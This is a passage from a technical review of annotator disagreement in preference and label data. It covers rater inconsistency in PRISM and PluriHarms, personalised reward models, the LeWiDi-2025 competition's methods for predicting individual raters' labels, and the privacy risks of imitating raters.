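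Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels don't reflect a preference. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical answers differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the cases there was nothing to have a preference about. In another 14, the person seemed to have weighed real considerations differently each time. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

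These cases can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent, and a chatbot is most likely to repeat itself word for word in trivial exchanges such as greetings. Participants also rated several answers at once, so the greeting may have scored 100 beside worse answers and 10 beside better ones. The paper's overall figures for PRISM are hard to reconcile. Only 20% of 683 similar pairs differed by 15 points or more, yet the paper reports an average difference of 23.7. For both figures to be right, the differences of 15 points or more would have to average almost 60, but those in the 44 cases averaged 35.

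PluriHarms provides stronger evidence. When two prompts asked for the same harmful thing in different words, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one wording of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, because those raters tended to see less harm. But someone who scores nearly every prompt above 90 can't be very inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for people who rate everything as harmful. Raters should not be excluded for using the middle of the scale.

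A second argument comes from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that people who label under stress, for instance after reviewing disturbing material, may come to favour different answers, such as emotionally validating ones. Comparisons would cancel the effect of a passing state that only made raters harsher, as they do any other offset, but not the effect of one that changed which answers raters prefer. Suppose that rested raters prefer a blunt, accurate answer to a soothing one 60% of the time, and strained raters do so 40% of the time. If strained raters provide 70% of the labels, the blunt answer wins only 46% of comparisons overall. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make that figure more precise without moving it closer to the rested raters' 60%.

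Repeating a small share of the comparisons in later sessions would help to separate these explanations:

- If raters mostly repeat their choices, they have settled preferences, at least over that period.
- If their choices vary without any pattern, they may have no preference or may find the answers equally good. In both cases, the reward model should learn that there is little difference.
- If many raters shift in the same direction after long or distressing work, their state is affecting the labels. Detecting this requires a record of what they did beforehand.
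- If choices change with the wording or the order of the answers, the task needs fixing.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that repeat ratings can't reveal a rater who consistently interprets "helpful" differently from other raters.

A few repeats per rater are enough to estimate a panel's average consistency, but not the consistency of one rater. With ten repeats, the estimate for one rater has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With ten repeats from each of 100 raters, the average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, or somewhat more if raters differ in how consistent they are.

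### Giving each rater their own tastes

A slope and an offset can't represent a rater who likes different things from other people. Suppose half of all raters like detailed answers and half dislike them equally strongly. A reward model trained on everyone's choices will give detail a weight of zero. Calibration can't fix this, because zero times any slope is still zero. The model will be right half the time on pairs that differ only in detail. If it instead gave each rater a weight of +1 or −1 for detail, it would be right 73% of the time on pairs that differ by one unit of detail.

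*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses a reward model in which each person has their own weight for every feature of an answer. A neural network infers these weights from examples of the person's choices, so it doesn't need retraining for each new rater. Sun and colleagues prove that their network can stay wrong about some new raters however many of their choices it is given. Adding the time each choice took solves the problem, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

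They describe this as a limit of yes-or-no choices, but the proof covers only a simple network that decodes the choices linearly. Liu and colleagues explain that ordinary logistic regression can estimate such weights from choices, and with enough varied comparisons it would work for a new rater too. Response times could still reduce the number of comparisons needed.

The main obstacle is the small number of comparisons per rater. In the example, five comparisons between answers that differed only in level of detail would identify a rater's taste correctly 87% of the time. But real answers differ in many ways at once, and PRISM provides only about 19 usable pairs per person. A model with ten weights per rater would have to rely heavily on data from other raters, by shrinking each rater's weights towards the average or by sorting raters into groups.

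Raj compared PEBS with P-GenRM, a reward model of the second type that learns groups of users from the data. P-GenRM requires more computation for each prediction, but it reduced the error in predicting scores in new conversations by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS. Some of what PEBS treats as noise is therefore predictable. Unlike calibration, a model of tastes can also change which answer it expects a rater to choose, which makes its task similar to predicting individual text labels.

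Even if we know everyone's tastes, we still have to decide how to train a chatbot that everyone will share. Kirk and colleagues estimated that if even the most popular model in their American sample were shown beside three others picked at random, it would be a participant's top choice only 45% of the time. Some of the other 55% must be occasion noise, since people often contradict their own choices within days, but we would need repeated ratings to tell how much.

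## Individual labels: predicting what a particular annotator will say

If raters have lasting habits and tastes, a model that learns them should be able to predict labels that a rater hasn't given yet. The third Learning With Disagreements competition tested this on four sets of texts, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe:

| Dataset | Question | Possible answers | Items | Raters |
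|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | Is this reply to a social media post ironic? (nine languages) | yes or no | 18,778 | 506 |
| Sarcasm | How sarcastic is this response? | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
| Paraphrase | Do these two questions ask the same thing? | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| Inference | Does the first text imply the second, contradict it or neither? | one or more of the three | 500 | 4 |

The competition had two tasks. The first was to predict the distribution of labels for an item, such as 60% "ironic" and 40% "not ironic". The second was to predict the label a particular rater, identified by a code, gave the item. Fifteen teams took part, and 11 attempted the second task.

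The organisers' main baseline gave every item the most common label in the training data. The table compares it with the three leading teams on the second task. For irony and inference, the figures are the percentage of wrong answers. For sarcasm and paraphrase, they are the average error as a percentage of the scale's length, so an error of 15.6% is about 0.8 points on the sarcasm scale.

| Method | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
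|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label for everything | 31.6% | 23.9% | 36.2% | 34.5% |
| Opt-ICL (first overall) | 28.9% | 15.6% | 11.9% | 27.0% |
| DeMeVa (second) | 30.0% | 17.2% | 13.4% | 22.8% |
| twinhter (third) | 31.9% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 12.4% |

Opt-ICL also won the first task. On irony, its predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline.

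All three leading teams built their distributions from predictions for individual raters, but a team called PromotionGo tied with Opt-ICL for first place on irony without using any information about the raters.

The margins on irony are small. Opt-ICL was the only system that predicted individual labels significantly better than the baseline. The results for paraphrase and inference are less certain, because each test had only 50 items and the same four raters.

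### Three ways to represent a rater

One design gives each rater their own output layer, or head. A shared network turns the text into a list of numbers, and each head uses those numbers to predict one rater's label. *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring* (Gaudeau, 2025) reports that Davani and colleagues tested this design on hate speech and emotion in 2022, and that it outperformed a model trained on aggregated labels.

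Separate heads need a lot of data. If the network represents a text with 768 numbers, a common size, a head for a yes/no question has about 1,500 weights to learn, but the raters in the sarcasm data provided only about 29 training labels each.

The second design gives each rater a short learned vector, perhaps 16 numbers, and a shared network combines it with the text. Raters who label alike end up with similar vectors, so what the network learns from one of them helps it predict the others' labels. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of such models, Xu and Jurgens (2026) explain that this design can handle thousands of raters with few labels each.

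The third design puts some of the rater's past labels in a language model's prompt and asks for the next one. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe how the winning system did this with a version of Google's Gemma 3 that has 12 billion parameters:

1. They trained the model on more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary or are uncertain.
2. They trained it further on each competition dataset, with the labels grouped by rater.
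3. For each prediction, they filled the prompt with the rater's demographics and a random selection of their past labels, about 16 for irony and 29 to 35 for the other datasets. They then added the new item.
4. They read off the probability that the model assigned to each possible label. For yes/no questions they submitted the most probable label, and for scales they submitted the median, which minimises the expected error.

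The second step mattered most on the two large datasets. Without it, the error on irony rose to 31.6%, no better than the baseline.

The runner-up submission, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), showed GPT-4o ten of the rater's past labels instead of training a model. The third-placed team, twinhter, trained a much smaller language model on pairs of a text and a rater. It did best where there were only four raters, each with hundreds of training labels.

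### How much is just the rater's average?

A model can predict individuals better without learning anything about their tastes. Suppose a model that sees only the text predicts the panel's average sarcasm score for four responses. In their earlier labels, rater P averaged one point above the panel and rater Q one point below, so we add 1 to the predictions for P and subtract 1 from those for Q:

| Response | Prediction from text | P's score | Adjusted prediction for P | Q's score | Adjusted prediction for Q |
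|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Predicting from the text alone gives an average error of 1 point, and adding one number per rater halves it. To remove the remaining error, the model would have to learn why P and Q differ so much on response 2 but agree on response 4.

The competition's baseline predicted the same label for all raters, so beating it doesn't show that a system has learned anyone's tastes. On irony, predicting each rater's own most common label instead would change the prediction only for raters who choose the label that is less common overall more than half the time. If raters' shares of that label are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, this change would reduce the error by about 2.9 points, slightly more than Opt-ICL's whole gain of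 2.7. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would reduce the error by only 0.3, so how impressive the winning score is depends on how much the raters' shares vary.

Offsets, meaning how much higher or lower each rater scores on average, could also explain the other results. On sarcasm, Opt-ICL's error was 18.5% with one past label in the prompt and 15.6% with about 29. A model that learned only offsets would improve too, because 29 labels give a much better estimate of a rater's average than one does. Offsets also accounted for most of the gain from calibrating individual raters' scores for chatbot answers in PRISM.

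Ignatev and colleagues' models learned real differences between individual raters, but these were differences in how the raters used the scale. One of the four paraphrase raters often gave a 0 to unrelated questions where the others gave negative scores. The models reproduced this pattern, and they never predicted a 0 for two raters who rarely gave one.

They also compared two ways of choosing the ten past labels. One picked texts similar to the new item, and the other matched the rater's usual mix of labels. If the models relied on a rater's tastes for particular kinds of text, similar examples should have helped more. With GPT-4o they helped slightly on irony (29.4% against 30.0%) but not on sarcasm (17.5% against 17.2%). This is weak evidence that the models don't rely on such tastes, because the similarity method mostly found texts on similar topics, and two texts on the same topic can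 be sarcastic in very different ways.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and includes better baselines. One baseline predicts each rater's own mean, and another predicts the mean of the other labels for the same text. Most types of algorithm beat these baselines on average, so they learn something more than these means. But on some datasets a simple mean beat every other algorithm, most often the mean for the text. The example with P and Q combines the two means, but none of the paper's baselines did. Comparison with such a baseline would isolate what a model has learned about raters' tastes.

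### Demographics or past labels?

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of the winning system's prompt to see which ones mattered:

| Prompt | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and many past labels | 28.9% | 15.6% | 11.9% | 27.0% |
| Many past labels only | 29.5% | 15.6% | 12.2% | 26.8% |
| Demographics and one past label | 30.5% | 18.5% | 21.6% | 32.1% |

Past labels were far more useful than demographics. Removing demographics made a significant difference only on irony, where it raised the error by 0.6 points. Removing all but one past label raised the error significantly on every dataset.

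*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, helps explain why demographics sometimes seem to help predict a rater's labels. The study trained Llama 3 8B on about 148,000 labels from 2,614 raters, who had judged intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety or sentiment. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a code identifying the rater, or both.

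When the model was tested on new texts but with raters from the training data, demographics improved its predictions on all five tasks. A code identifying each rater improved them much more, and adding demographics to the code gave no further improvement. The code itself contains no information about the rater, so everything the model associated with it came from that rater's training labels.

Adding demographics barely improved predictions for raters who weren't in the training data. If the model had learned how older women, for example, tend to judge politeness, its predictions should have improved for new older women too.

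Orlikowski and colleagues found that the earlier improvement came mainly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. A demographic description identifies these people individually, as a code would. Predictions for raters with common profiles improved little. People with rare profiles might also have more distinctive views, but this wouldn't explain why identifying raters by code worked so much better than describing them.

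The same effect may explain why a team from McMaster University found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions in the competition. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so a detailed profile could have helped the model to recognise individuals.

However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Fleisig and colleagues (2023) in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than codes identifying each rater did. Demographics may also matter more when the texts concern the raters' own groups, as they did for race in the Berkeley hate speech data. A trait that predicts individual ratings only weakly can still reflect a real difference between group averages. But for predicting how one person will label, even a few dozen of their labels are usually more useful than a questionnaire about their background.

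### Who is predicted badly?

Lowmanstone and colleagues also tested whether the algorithms predicted some raters' labels less accurately than others'. For each rater, they calculated how often other people labelled the same texts differently and what share of the texts the rater had left unlabelled. They related both measures to the algorithms' squared error for that rater, as a fraction of the largest possible squared error on the scale. They compared raters only within the same dataset and for the same algorithm.

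| One standard deviation more of | Change in squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with others | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Unlabelled texts | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

For an algorithm that answers yes or no, a difference of 0.025 means 2.5 more wrong answers per hundred. On a scale from 1 to 5, it adds 0.4 to the squared error, which would raise a typical error of 1 point to about 1.2. The effect is modest, but it remained when the researchers left out any one of the six families of algorithms and when they resampled the 16 families of datasets.

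The result for unlabelled texts is harder to interpret. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that predictions are unlikely to be much less accurate for people who withhold their ratings, but they acknowledge that their data are correlational. People who label a lot may differ from those who label little, for example by working faster and less carefully, which could hide the benefit of more data. Sorensen and Choi varied the number of past labels for the same raters and found that it mattered a great deal.

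A rater who often disagrees with others may be noisy, or may consistently apply an unusual standard. Suppose two raters each depart from the panel's answer on 40% of yes/no questions. The first does so at random, so they would change their answer on 48% of questions if asked again (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and no model could predict their answers with less than 40% error. The second always follows a rule that the panel doesn't share, so a model that learned the rule would make no errors. A model that always predicts the panel's answer would be wrong 40% of the time for both raters.

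The study can't distinguish raters with unusual but consistent views from raters who answer at random. It kept only one label per rater for each text, and when someone had given conflicting labels to duplicate texts, the researchers picked one at random, which discarded the evidence needed to tell the two apart. Without repeated labels, researchers could give the model more and more of a rater's labels and track its error. The error should keep falling for a rater with unusual but consistent views and level off early for one who answers at random.

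Raters' own inconsistency probably accounts for a good part of the remaining error. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that rate held for yes/no labels, a model that always predicted each rater's usual answer would still be wrong 15–25% of the time, depending on how the inconsistency was spread over the items. The winning system's 28.9% error on irony may therefore be closer to the lowest achievable error than it looks.

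### Explanations as a signature

Raters' explanations carry more information about them than their labels, which carry very little. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied the explanations that raters wrote for the competition's inference and paraphrase datasets, each of which had only four raters.

They measured features of each rater's writing, such as length and the use of words like "might". Then they shuffled the raters' names within each item 5,000 times, which kept the content the same but broke the link between explanations by the same person. In both datasets, the differences between raters were much larger with the real names than with the shuffled ones.

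Next, they trained a classifier on 250 inference items to identify which of the four raters had written a label and explanation, and tested it on another 250. To reduce the influence of the topic, they converted the text into vectors and removed the component that pointed in the same direction as the item's vector. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time for a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time.

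A single explanation is weak evidence of which rater wrote it, but many explanations together are strong evidence. The input included the labels, so some of this may reflect labeling habits, such as choosing "neutral" often. Telling four people apart is also much easier than telling 500 apart. The researchers split the data by item, not by date, so "stable" here means consistent from item to item, and the result doesn't show that the raters would explain themselves the same way a year later.

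Chen and colleagues then trained small language models to imitate each rater. After ordinary training on the rater's own labels and explanations, the better of two models predicted 63.8% of the inference labels correctly, compared with 53.5% when it only saw 50 examples in its prompt. A further round of training taught the model to prefer the target rater's explanation to another rater's explanation of the same label. This made its explanations more recognisable as the target rater's, but label accuracy fell slightly to 62.7%.

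Even then, the imitation was hard to detect in single answers. A language model judge matched an imitation to the right person among the four 32.8% of the time for inference and 56.0% for paraphrase. Two people who compared 50 inference examples also ranked the further-trained model first. On one measure, some imitations were almost as recognisable as the rater's own writing. The researchers warn that scores above that level would indicate exaggerated habits rather than greater authenticity.

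### Choosing whose judgement to represent

Xu and Jurgens describe *Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022), which predicts the votes of individual raters and lets the user choose which raters' predictions to combine as a jury. For example, a forum for a particular community could give its members more seats on the jury. Models that predict individual raters can also fill in missing labels when each item has few ratings, and identify items on which people are likely to disagree.

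The jury's accuracy is limited by how well the model predicts its least predictable members. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of everyone else would call a comment toxic. A jury with equal numbers from both should give 50%. If the model instead predicts 50% for the first group, halfway towards the other group's rate, the jury gives only 40%. Adding seats for a minority then changes the verdict less than it should, and the user may wrongly conclude that the minority's views hardly differ.

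Demographics are a poor substitute for a person's labels, so a developer who wants a group represented has to collect labels from enough of its members to cover the range of opinion within the group.

A model that predicts a rater perfectly will also reproduce that rater's mistakes, and its accuracy does not distinguish these mistakes from the rater's considered views. The model also cannot determine who should be on the jury or how many votes each group should have.

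Finally, raters may not want to be imitated. Chen and colleagues argue that models of individual raters require consent and shouldn't be used to infer private traits. Removing names may not keep raters anonymous, since in Chen and colleagues' study, 50 explanations were almost always enough to identify which of four people had written them.
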